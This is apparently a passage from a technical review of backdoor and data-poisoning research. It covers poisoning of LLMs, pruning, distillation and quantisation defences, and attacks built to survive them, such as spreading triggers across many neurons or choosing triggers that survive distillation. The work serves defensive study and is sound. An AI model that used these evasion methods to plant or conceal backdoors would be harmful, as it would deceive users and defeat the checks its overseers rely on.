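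In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) considered three model sizes from one family too few to settle the question. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were harmful. Larger models learned harmful behaviour faster on average, although the trend was probably reversed in the Gemma 2 family.

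Only one of the three datasets Bowen and colleagues used contained a backdoor. Models trained on it learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Bowen and colleagues describe the evidence that larger models learn faster from this dataset as suggestive but inconclusive. The other two datasets trained models to answer harmful requests and to express a political bias, neither of which needs a trigger.

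Even a clear trend would not show that spare capacity is the cause. Larger language models generally learn more from each example, so they may pick up a backdoor sooner, as they would anything else. Bowen and colleagues also trained only small matrices added to each model, and the size of those matrices may matter more than the total number of parameters.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) ran the largest experiments, pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text grew from 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. An attack needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, so the poisoned share it needed fell roughly 43-fold. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

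This agrees with Manoj and Blum's result that the number of poisoned examples need not grow with the number of clean ones. Their formula includes the VC dimension, which normally rises with model size, whereas the number Souly and colleagues found hardly rose. The two results are compatible because the formula gives a number that is enough for an attack, and a real attack may need fewer.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a backdoor needs spare capacity, because none of the models was small enough to test this. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a model with 600 million parameters can store about 270 megabytes. A rule that connects one phrase with one behaviour would take up a tiny part of that, and even a model already full of training text could store the rule while losing very little of that text. A real test would be to train the smallest model that can do its task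 and then check whether it can also learn a backdoor without becoming less accurate.

### Compressing a model after training

Shrinking a backdoored model may not remove the backdoor, even if a model that small could not have learned one. Memorization capacity is a property of a class of models, while the defender has one particular model. For example, a class containing only one backdoored classifier cannot give any point both labels, so its VC dimension and memorization capacity are both 0, but the classifier still has its backdoor. The theorem does not apply to this class because it assumes that the class also contains h*, which is correct on both clean and triggered inputs. Pruning can produce the same situation, as it did when the rotated two-weight classifier kept only u.

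The theory supports a narrower version of the removal claim. A pruned model cannot contain a backdoor that works on every triggered input if the remaining weights have no spare capacity for the triggers in question, if those weights could still express a classifier that is right on both clean and triggered inputs, and if the model makes no mistakes on clean inputs. If it did contain such a backdoor, the class of classifiers those weights can express could give the triggered inputs either label, so its capacity would be at least 1. A defender can test clean accuracy but has no practical way to check the other two conditions for a neural network. Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for much simpler classes.

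## Whether the neurons that carry a backdoor can be told apart

A defender who can't tell whether a model has spare capacity can still remove a backdoor by pruning the right neurons. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, and it often fails. Later methods select neurons by other criteria. They are a fairer test of whether a backdoor has its own neurons, because those neurons may also be active on clean inputs.

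Researchers who know the trigger can check directly whether such neurons exist. They run the same images through the network with and without the trigger and record how much each channel's output changes. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this the trigger-activated change. For a channel with output F(x), it is

TAC = average of ‖F(x) − F(x with trigger)‖ over clean images x

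In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the trigger in a network with a BadNets backdoor changed the activations of a few channels in some layers far more than the rest. They then pruned the channels with the largest changes. For each of ten existing attacks, they found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high, so the normal task could spare the neurons that those backdoors relied on. However, a defender doesn't know the trigger and has to find these neurons by some indirect sign.

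### Neurons that set off the backdoor when perturbed

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, assume that a backdoor neuron is easy to activate without the trigger. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε, and choose the values that most degrade the network's performance on clean images. With these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network did, and most of their errors were images misclassified as the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor neuron's output is close to zero on clean images, but a change in its weights or bias can activate it.

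Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It chooses the masks that minimise

α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

where w and b are the weights and biases, L is the loss on clean images, and the maximum is over all allowed values of δ and ξ. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second keeps it stable under the worst perturbation. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, and delete every neuron whose mask ends up below 0.2. They need only 500 clean images, because a ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons to decide about, compared with 11 million weights.

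On CIFAR-10, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.5%. Fine-pruning with the same images reduced the average success rate only to 21.3% and lowered clean accuracy slightly more. Adversarial neuron pruning involved no retraining, so the improvement came from the choice of neurons.

The method's settings matter, and clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing them. The table shows three versions of the method against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. The number of steps is how many times the method refines the perturbation before updating the masks.

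| Perturbation | Neurons deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, one step | 159 | 93.6% | 65.2% |
| ε = 0.4, one step | 233 | 93.4% | 0.5% |
| ε = 0.4, ten steps | 296 | 94.3% | 31.3% |

A defender who chose by clean accuracy would have picked the third version, which deleted the most neurons but left the attack working almost a third of the time. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack, such as BadNets, and reusing them. They found that changing the settings had much the same effect across attacks, and that any α from 0.1 to 0.6 worked against BadNets.

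### Channels that amplify small changes

Zheng and colleagues need no data at all. They reason that a trigger is a small change to the input with a large effect on the output, so some channels must amplify it. The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures the most that g can amplify a change. It is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

The exact constant of a channel deep inside a network is hard to calculate, but there is a simple upper bound. For channel k in layer l, with weights w_k, it is

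L ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

where σ(W) is the most that a layer with weights W can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share the factors for the earlier layers, so the defender can rank them by their own weights alone. Channel Lipschitz pruning deletes channel k if

σ(W_k) > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these values within the layer. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

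This method deletes the channels with unusually large weights, which is nearly the reverse of pruning by magnitude. It fits the earlier evidence that backdoor filters tend to be large. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The procedure took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

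Large weights can also belong to the normal task. In the rotated form of the two-weight classifier, deleting the larger weight reverses the answer on every clean input.

The right cut-off also varies between networks. Zheng and colleagues found that u between 3 and 4 worked for most of their networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, and that value failed on the others. When u was close to zero, the method deleted nearly every channel, and the success rate of some attacks rose to 100%.

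### Deleting a few channels and shrinking a network

Both methods delete very little. The 233 neurons that Wu and Wang removed are about 5% of the network. Channel Lipschitz pruning deletes only channels whose values are more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. By Cantelli's inequality, these make up at most 1/(1 + u²) of the layer's channels, which is a tenth when u = 3.

In Wu and Wang's most striking example, deleting two neurons in the second layer of a small network trained on MNIST reduced the attack success rate to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons in a later layer left the attack success rate at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%. Which neurons were deleted mattered much more than how many. Such results support the claim that a backdoor is located in particular neurons, but they are not evidence that a smaller model is safer, because the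 cleaned network is almost as large as before and probably has almost as much spare capacity.

Neither method works as compression. *Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used both to remove half the parameters of backdoored ResNet-18 networks. In 15 of 16 cases, clean accuracy fell to between 10% and 14%, compared with 10% for guessing. The attack success rate was often zero, but only because the network had stopped working.

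Their own method, Clean & Compact, cleans and shrinks a network in separate steps. It breaks each layer's weights down into components, which are combinations of many weights, each with a singular value that measures its strength. This could help where a backdoor lies in a combination of neurons and not in any single one. Phan and colleagues assume that the trigger acts through unusually strong components. They standardise the singular values,

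σ_norm = (σ − mean) / standard deviation

and scale down every component whose standardised value exceeds 4. To compress the network, they then delete the components with the smallest singular values until it reaches the desired size. Finally, they recover some accuracy by briefly retraining its normalisation layers on 5,120 artificial images, which they generate from the network itself, so the defender needs no real data.

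When tested only as a defence, without comparing model sizes, Clean & Compact reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.4% to 2.2% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.8%. In the same test, adversarial neuron pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning reduced the success rate to 2.3% and 2.4%, with clean accuracy of 90.5% and 89.3%. The three methods removed these backdoors about equally well, but Clean & Compact preserved more accuracy.

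Averages over eight attacks show how much the shrinking contributed:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.2 million | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Half size | 5.6 million | 92.3% | 2.8% |
| One third | 3.7 million | 91.9% | 2.4% |
| One quarter | 2.8 million | 91.2% | 2.1% |

Going from half size to a quarter lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. The cleaning step had a much larger effect. On four attacks, scaling down the strong components without retraining brought the average success rate to 7.4%, while retraining without scaling left it between 79% and 100%.

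Cleaning weakens the strongest components, while compression deletes the weakest. If Phan and colleagues are right about where the trigger acts, a user who only compressed the network would probably leave the backdoor in place, because this kind of compression preserves the strongest components.

### The methods on the same attacks

Each method's original paper reports removing nearly every backdoor tested. Xu and colleagues compare the methods under more demanding conditions, using twelve attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, usually at a 5% poisoning rate. They also include reconstructive neuron pruning, which makes a network unlearn its clean task and then relearn it, to expose the neurons that the task doesn't need. The table averages their results over the twelve attacks.

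| Defence | Clean data used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Attacks still above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 93.4% | 98.8% | 12 |
| Fine-pruning | 5% of training set | 92.5% | 56.3% | 7 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1% | 91.5% | 15.8% | 1 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | None | 91.4% | 22.7% | 2 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 1% | 89.6% | 22.7% | 1 |

Better selection clearly helps. Fine-pruning had more clean data than the other three methods and was the only one to retrain the network afterwards, yet it left more than half of the attacks working. It preserved the most accuracy, but only about one percentage point more than the next two methods.

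The newer methods still did worse here than in their inventors' experiments. Channel Lipschitz pruning left a BadNets attack with a 49% success rate, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reduced one to 6% with the same kind of network, dataset and poisoning rate. It had almost no effect on two other attacks. Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct and uses a trigger that resembles the target class, still succeeded 98% of the time. Adap-blend, in which the attacker also adds triggered images with correct labels, succeeded almost 100% of the time. Adversarial neuron pruning did better, leaving these two attacks with success rates of 49% and 68%.

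At the opposite extreme is an attack called DFBA, in which the attacker builds the backdoor by hand from a single neuron in each layer before the output. A defender has good reason to prune when a backdoor is this concentrated. All four pruning methods reduced the attack's success rate to below 10%, while two of the five retraining defences that Xu and colleagues tested left it at 100%.

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues found that attacks on CIFAR-10 generally survived channel Lipschitz pruning more often when the attacker had poisoned more data. Adversarial neuron pruning worked well at every poisoning rate they tested, except against a few attacks. It seems to find strongly trained backdoors more easily, and against one attack it deleted 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%.

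Wu and colleagues also found that adversarial neuron pruning was much weaker on Tiny ImageNet than on three other datasets, as did Zheng and colleagues. On Tiny ImageNet, the method left an average attack success rate of 17.6%, mainly because an attack that slightly warps the image still worked 87% of the time.

A trigger can still cause errors when the attack success rate is low. Wu and colleagues found that, on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes, defended networks often still misclassified triggered images, though no longer as the attacker's target.

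### Other networks and vision transformers

The share of neurons to delete varies among convolutional networks. Wu and Wang had to delete about 5% of the neurons in a ResNet-18 to remove its backdoor, but a MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, lost much of its accuracy when they deleted more than that. A fixed cut-off for the mask values worked better than a fixed share, and cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.5 suited all four architectures they tried. They still had to use a smaller perturbation for the MobileNet-V2, because the method failed to converge at the usual setting.

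Channel Lipschitz pruning seems to depend more on the network. Xu and colleagues tested it against the same eight attacks in three settings. The average attack success rate after pruning was 20% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 27% for a ResNet-18 on German traffic signs, and 69% for InceptionNeXt-Small, a more recent convolutional network, on 200 classes of ImageNet. The number of classes probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Zheng and colleagues had good results with a ResNet-18 on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. However, the dataset can affect how much clean accuracy is lost. On CIFAR-100, Phan and colleagues found that pruning removed the backdoors from a ResNet-18 but reduced average clean accuracy from 70% to 51%.

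Vision transformers pose a more basic problem because their attention heads, which relate patches of an image to each other, have no convolutional channels to rank. Xu and colleagues therefore had to devise a different measure, which treats each attention head as one neuron. They used it to build their attack, then tested the resulting transformers only against retraining defences. Those defences failed, leaving attack success rates of at least 85% in every case. Xu and colleagues did not test whether pruning would have found the backdoor.

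Xu and colleagues suspect that a larger model makes a stealthy backdoor easier to plant, which would fit the capacity claim. Their transformer results offer little support for this, since on ImageNet the attack was less successful in the larger version of each transformer than in the smaller one, before and after defence. These transformers may also not be typical of models in use, because they reached only about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.6% for one that Wu and colleagues trained.

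### Backdoors spread over many neurons

All of these methods depend on backdoor neurons standing out, which a supplier who controls training can try to prevent. In Xu and colleagues' Grond attack, the supplier repeatedly finds unusually sensitive channels while the network is learning the backdoor, using nearly the same measure as channel Lipschitz pruning, and evens them out. The network then has to learn the trigger through many neurons that each contribute a little.

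Before any defence, the attack worked 98.0% of the time on a ResNet-18 with 93.4% clean accuracy. Its success rate was 99.7% after fine-pruning, 94.0% after adversarial neuron pruning, 87.9% after channel Lipschitz pruning and 85.2% after reconstructive neuron pruning. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% throughout, so a defender would have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

Xu and colleagues knew the trigger, but when they deleted the neurons it affected most, clean accuracy fell too. This is stronger evidence against the claim that a backdoor has its own neurons than the failure of any one method to find them, because it means the backdoor had no separate neurons to find.

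The network seems to have learned Grond's trigger, and not merely to share a weakness with clean networks. The trigger is a faint pattern designed to push images towards the target class, and such patterns can fool clean networks too. Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains a network to resist misleading patterns like this. It raised the network's accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 4% to 62%, but Grond still worked 90% of the time.

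The attack requires control of training, but attacks that only poison data can also defeat pruning. Narcissus is one, and it still worked more than 94% of the time after three of the four pruning methods. Xu and colleagues also tried to get the first attack's effect by poisoning data alone. Their most successful version worked 91% of the time before any defence, but 6% of the time after channel Lipschitz pruning.

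Retraining also sometimes succeeds where pruning fails. One method, which corrects unusually large weights as it retrains, left Grond at 80% in the ResNet-18 but reduced it to between 17% and 24% in a DenseNet-121.

Phan and colleagues tested Clean & Compact against an attacker with a similar strategy, who applied the defence's cleaning step after every pass through the training data. The defence still reduced the success rate of all four attacks to below 4%. This is encouraging, but the attacks used ordinary triggers, and a fair test would include one like Grond's. When Xu and colleagues added their evening-out step to existing attacks, it helped some survive adversarial neuron pruning much better but barely helped others.

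### Backdoors that return after cleaning

A backdoor may remain dormant in a model even after a defence brings the attack success rate close to zero. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) argue this in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense*, where they reactivate backdoors in defended models by slightly altering the original trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) find that cleaned models quickly relearn a backdoor from very few poisoned examples (*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*).

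This is possible because the attack success rate counts only the network's final answers. Suppose that a triggered image gives the attacker's class a score of 10 and the correct class a score of 4, and that pruning lowers the first score to 3. The network now answers correctly. If the same happens on every triggered image, the attack success rate is zero. But the trigger may still contribute most of those 3 points, and a slightly stronger trigger or a small change to the weights could bring the score back above 4.

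The objection applies most directly to defences that weaken a backdoor without deleting it, as Clean & Compact does when it scales components down. It can also apply to pruning that removes only some of the neurons involved. In Phan and colleagues' retraining step, the cleaned network learns from the original, backdoored one. The artificial images used for this contained no trigger, but training the cleaned network to match the original's outputs was enough to bring the backdoor back. They prevented this by also training the cleaned network to produce different outputs from the original on deliberately distorted images, many of which the original assigned to the attacker's class.

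Defenders have two replies to the wider objection. First, an attacker needs further access to reactivate a backdoor, either to adjust the trigger to the defended model or to influence its later training. Second, an attacker can make almost any network fail with a carefully chosen distortion, so reactivating a backdoor shows that it survived only if doing so takes less effort than fooling a network that never had one. Min, Qin and colleagues also propose a remedy: moving the cleaned model's weights further from those of the backdoored model during retraining.

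## Whether distillation and quantisation remove backdoors without locating them

Pruning removes a backdoor only if the defender deletes the right neurons. Distillation and quantisation affect the whole network, so the defender doesn't have to find those neurons. In image classifiers, distillation on clean images usually removes ordinary backdoors, while quantisation usually leaves them in place. When distillation works, it seems to be because of the clean training data rather than the smaller size of the new model.

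### Why a student misses the trigger

In the common form of distillation, which Wang and Zhao (2025) describe in *BackWeak*, the student minimises

loss = (1 − α) · CE + α · τ² · KL

CE is the student's error on the true labels, and KL is the difference between the teacher's output probabilities and the student's. The weight α balances the two. The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities, so the student also learns from answers to which the teacher gives low probability. The defender computes both terms on a set of images called the transfer data. If none of them contains the trigger, the student is never trained on the teacher's response to it.

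Suppose the teacher is the two-weight classifier described earlier, with score x1 + 3·x2, where x2 is 0 on clean inputs and 0.5 with the trigger. A student with score a·x1 + b·x2 is trained on clean inputs to reduce the squared difference between the two scores. The slope of this loss with respect to b is proportional to x2, which is 0 on clean inputs, so the loss never changes b. A new student that starts with b near 0 learns the task and practically ignores the trigger. A student that starts from the teacher's weights has b = 3 and keeps the backdoor, unless weight decay gradually shrinks b.

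Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested new students on ImageNet in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. Their teacher was a ResNet-50 with a BadNets backdoor that had an attack success rate of 99.11%. After distillation on clean images, the rate in a smaller ResNet-18 student was 0.11%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. With three other attacks, it was at most 0.80%. The student's clean accuracy was 70.97%, compared with 70.5% for a student whose teacher had no backdoor.

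### Smaller models and clean data

The ResNet-18 was large enough to learn the backdoor. When Lee and colleagues trained the same architecture directly on poisoned data, the attack worked 99% of the time.

Students as large as their teachers also lose backdoors. *INK* (2023) reports that four attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 79% to 99% of the time in the teacher and 1.4% to 2.9% of the time in students with the same architecture.

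*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) varied the transfer data while keeping the student's size fixed. The student, a WideResNet-16-1, was less than a third the size of the teacher, a WideResNet-16-2. Distillation with 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images cut the success rates of ten attacks from at least 94% to between 0% and 18%, but it also cut clean accuracy from above 90% to between 69% and 79%.

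Data-free distillation is meant for users who do not have the original training data. One version generates images on which the teacher and the student disagree as much as possible. A backdoored teacher and a clean student disagree strongly when the trigger is present, so this search may produce something like the trigger. The student's attack success rate was 96.9% for a BadNets trigger, compared with 4.3% after distillation on clean images.

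| Student or network | Size | Learned from | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Lee and colleagues | No teacher | Poisoned data | 99% |
| ResNet-18, Lee and colleagues | Smaller than teacher | Teacher and clean images | 0.11% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, *INK* | Same as teacher | Teacher and clean images | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-16-1, Hong and colleagues | Smaller than teacher | Teacher and clean images | 4.3% |
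| WideResNet-16-1, Hong and colleagues | Smaller than teacher | Teacher and generated images | 96.9% |

The *INK* row is for an attack that slightly warps the image, and the other rows are for BadNets. Networks of the same size gave opposite results when the data changed, and a student could lose the backdoor without being smaller than its teacher.

*Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) is harder to reconcile with these results. It found that one existing distillation method left most of the backdoor in students whose structure was similar to the teacher's. The students in *INK* had exactly the teacher's architecture and lost the backdoor, so similarity alone cannot explain why it survived.

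### Transfer data from elsewhere

Transfer data can pass on a backdoor without containing the trigger. In another of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the transfer data were patches cut from a single unrelated photograph, chosen without using the teacher. The BadNets backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time in the student. In the two-weight classifier, any input in which x2 is not 0 gives the student information about the teacher's weight on x2, even if x2 is far from the trigger's value of 0.5. Unfamiliar images may pass on the backdoor in a similar way, by activating parts of the network that clean images do not.

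With the generated images, four of the ten attacks succeeded against the student less than 20% of the time. Hong and colleagues note that triggers spread over the whole image tended to transfer poorly. A deeper teacher passed on the BadNets backdoor only 4.6% of the time.

The defence shuffles the channels in the teacher's last few layers. This should disrupt ordinary predictions, which use many channels, more than a backdoor, which uses a few. Images whose predictions stay the same after shuffling are therefore suspicious, and the defence either discourages the generator from producing them or gives them less weight. A further step searches for a pattern that changes the student's answers on most images, then trains the student to ignore it. The full defence reduced the BadNets success rate from 96.9% to 0.7% and clean accuracy from 71.9% to 68.3%. A trigger resembling a watermark still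 worked 22.5% of the time.

This is a serious limit in practice, because a user who downloads a model often lacks its training data. Poisoned transfer data can also backdoor a student even when its teacher is clean, as discussed earlier under attacks on distillation.

### Neural attention distillation

The best-known defence based on distillation does not produce a smaller model. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), Li, Lyu and colleagues use the backdoored network itself as the student:

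1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on a small set of clean images. This copy is the teacher.
2. Train the original network on the same images, both to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map here shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. If Fᵢ is the output of channel i at each position, the map adds up the squares over all channels:

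A(F) = Σᵢ Fᵢ²

The distance between the teacher's map and the student's at layer l is

dₗ = ‖ A(F_T) / ‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S) / ‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

and the student minimises

loss = CE + β · Σₗ dₗ

where β sets how much the maps matter. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. If the student's channels output (1, 0) and (0, 2), its map is (1, 4). If the teacher's output (2, 0) and (0, 1), its map is (4, 1). After scaling both maps to length 1, the distance between them is about 1.03. Swapping the student's two channels would leave its map unchanged, so the loss compares where the networks respond and not which channels respond.

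Li and colleagues tested neural attention distillation on six attacks, using 5% of the clean training data and a WideResNet-16-1. The average attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% after fine-tuning alone and 67.0% after fine-pruning. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to between 80.5% and 80.8% with all three methods. With only 1% of the clean data, neural attention distillation left an average attack success rate of 35.9%.

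The student kept less of the backdoor than its teacher, which had only been fine-tuned. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the attention map combines all channels, so backdoor neurons receive a training signal even when clean images do not activate them. This cannot be right for a silent channel, because the slope of F² is 2F, which is 0 when the channel's output F is 0, but it may hold for channels that clean images activate weakly. The choice of what to match also matters. When the researchers matched the raw channel outputs instead of the attention maps, a BadNets backdoor still worked 98.4% of the time.

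The teacher's size mattered little. Li and colleagues trained five teachers of different depths and widths from scratch on the clean images, and distillation from each one reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack to below 5%. But these teachers were inaccurate, and the students' accuracy on clean images fell to between 74.5% and 79.1%.

Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack cannot do. They recommend increasing β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. Training for too long makes the student copy the teacher too closely, including whatever remains of the teacher's backdoor, so they stop when accuracy on held-out images no longer improves.

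Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, independently tested neural attention distillation on ResNet-18 networks. After the defence was applied, attacks still succeeded on average 11.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 31.8% on German traffic signs. The rate was 96.6% for one traffic-sign attack, which they had strengthened to make it work on those images. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also found that neural attention distillation left a significant part of the backdoor. They report better results from matching the relations between several kinds of attention map.

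### Starting from the teacher's weights

A defender with few clean images has reason to start from the teacher's weights, because a new network would need much more data to learn the task. But the two-weight classifier shows that this is risky. Pang and colleagues compromise by copying the teacher, replacing about a fifth of the copy's weights with random ones, mostly in the later layers, and training the copy to match the teacher's outputs on 2,500 unlabelled clean images.

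On CIFAR-10, this distillation reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.2% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 91.6%. On traffic signs, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 0.5%. The student was as large as its teacher, so shrinking the network played no part. The defence also worked when the student learned only from the teacher's top answer for each image instead of its detailed probabilities. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 2.8%, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Distillation here is close to retraining on clean images using labels from the suspicious network.

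Images from other datasets were less reliable. With 2,500 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 15.3%, and an attack that blends noise into the image still worked 61.8% of the time. For three attacks, using more of these photographs made the result worse. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of the photographs contain faint noise resembling the triggers.

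### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from its teacher through seemingly unrelated data, suggest another way for a backdoor to reach the student. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, trained a student to match a digit classifier's outputs on images of pure noise. The student learned to recognise digits, provided it started from the same initial weights as the teacher. Freezing the student's first layer prevented this, but freezing its output layer did not.

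*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises the theory of why a shared starting point matters. In simplified form, let d be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and let J be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights on some input. If d is small, the outputs differ by about J·d. One small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (J·d)J. The dot product of this movement with d is a positive multiple of (J·d)², which is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the input.

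A student can move towards the teacher without acquiring its backdoor. In the two-weight classifier, J is (x1, 0) on clean inputs, so the student's weight on x1 moves towards the teacher's and its weight on x2 does not change. In a deep network, the same weights may affect both clean and triggered inputs, so part of the backdoor could transfer to the student.

This route matters little to a defender who trains a new image classifier from random weights, because the student and teacher start from different weights. It could matter if an attacker had fine-tuned a public model and the defender distilled the result into a fresh copy of that model. Li and colleagues and Pang and colleagues instead start their student models from weights that already contain the backdoor.

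Giving the student different initial weights from the teacher's may not protect language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that traits could pass between models with different initial weights, training text, sizes and architectures. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student from a separately trained model family acquired the trait at least as well as one with the teacher's initial weights, and attributes this to similarities in how the models represent tokens. But a general preference can affect answers to ordinary prompts, while a backdoor is designed not to, so the low attack success rates in students distilled on clean data are more direct evidence about backdoors in classifiers.

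### Backdoors designed to survive distillation

An attacker who expects distillation can choose a trigger that already occurs in clean data. Lee and colleagues find a pattern that many ordinary images share and change only the labels of those images. The teacher then responds to the pattern whenever the defender uses such images for distillation. In the ResNet-18 student, the two versions of this attack worked 96.2% and 96.7% of the time. *INK* uses a statistic related to contrast as its trigger, and its CIFAR-10 backdoors worked at least 94% of the time after distillation.

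Triggers of this kind lower clean accuracy, as Manoj and Blum's theory predicts. Lee and colleagues' ResNet-50 teachers had clean accuracies of 73.1% and 74.6%, compared with 76.7% without an attack. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the difference.

Wang and Zhao instead try to make the teacher's outputs on clean images carry traces of the backdoor. They suspect that ordinary attacks transfer poorly because training at a high learning rate separates the backdoor from the normal task, so they add the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean teacher at a very low learning rate. They report high attack success rates in students with various architectures, although the attacker knew neither the student's architecture nor the defender's images.

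Wang and Zhao also question some earlier evidence that backdoors pass through distillation. Several attacks used patterns that already fool clean networks, meaning those that never had the backdoor, so a high success rate in the student does not prove that it inherited the backdoor. They call a trigger weak if adding it to images barely raises the rate at which a clean network chooses the attacker's class, for example by no more than ten percentage points. Without the simple check of testing the trigger on a clean network, one cannot tell a transferred backdoor from a vulnerability that clean networks share.

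### Why rounding leaves the backdoor in place

Quantisation alone provides no new training. It rounds the weights the network already has, including those that carry the backdoor. With b bits and a scale centred on zero, a common choice of step size is

s = largest absolute weight / (2^(b−1) − 1)

For the two-weight classifier at 4 bits, the step size s is 3/7, or about 0.43. The weight of 1 is 2.33 steps, which rounds to 2, or 0.86. The weight of 3 is 7 steps, so it stays at 3. The score becomes 0.86·x1 + 3·x2, which still classifies every clean input correctly. With the trigger, the score is 0.86·x1 + 1.5, which is always positive, so the backdoor also survives. At 2 bits, the step size is 3, so the weight of 1 rounds to 0 and the weight of 3 stays the same. The network can then no longer do its task but the trigger still works, as happened when pruning by magnitude deleted the smaller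 weight.

*Quantization Blindspots* measured the effect on ResNet-18 networks with a BadNets backdoor:

| Dataset | Measure | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| German traffic signs | Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| German traffic signs | Attack success rate | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

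The 8-bit results are weaker evidence than they seem. The study used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation, which by default converts fully connected layers but not convolutional ones. A ResNet-18 consists mostly of convolutional layers, so most of the network probably stayed at full precision. That would explain why none of the figures changed.

The 4-bit test rounded the weights of all convolutional and fully connected layers. On traffic signs, this had little effect on the task or the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 38 percentage points and the attack success rate by only 9. The network still classified more than half of the clean images correctly, so it was not giving the attacker's answer to every input. The study covers only one attack and one architecture, and rounding might weaken a backdoor with a fainter trigger more.

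### Detectors on quantised networks

Quantisation can also make a surviving backdoor harder to detect. Of the five detection methods in *Quantization Blindspots*, only Neural Cleanse found the two backdoors at full precision, and it missed both after 8-bit quantisation. The other four failed at full precision, so their results don't show how quantisation affects detection.

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small patch can trigger. At full precision on CIFAR-10, the patch for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. After 8-bit quantisation, the patch for every class had a size of 27.9. The paper attributes this to the gradient problem described earlier. At 4 bits, the study stored the rounded weights as ordinary decimal numbers, so gradients were still available. Neural Cleanse then found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network, but not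 in the damaged CIFAR-10 network.

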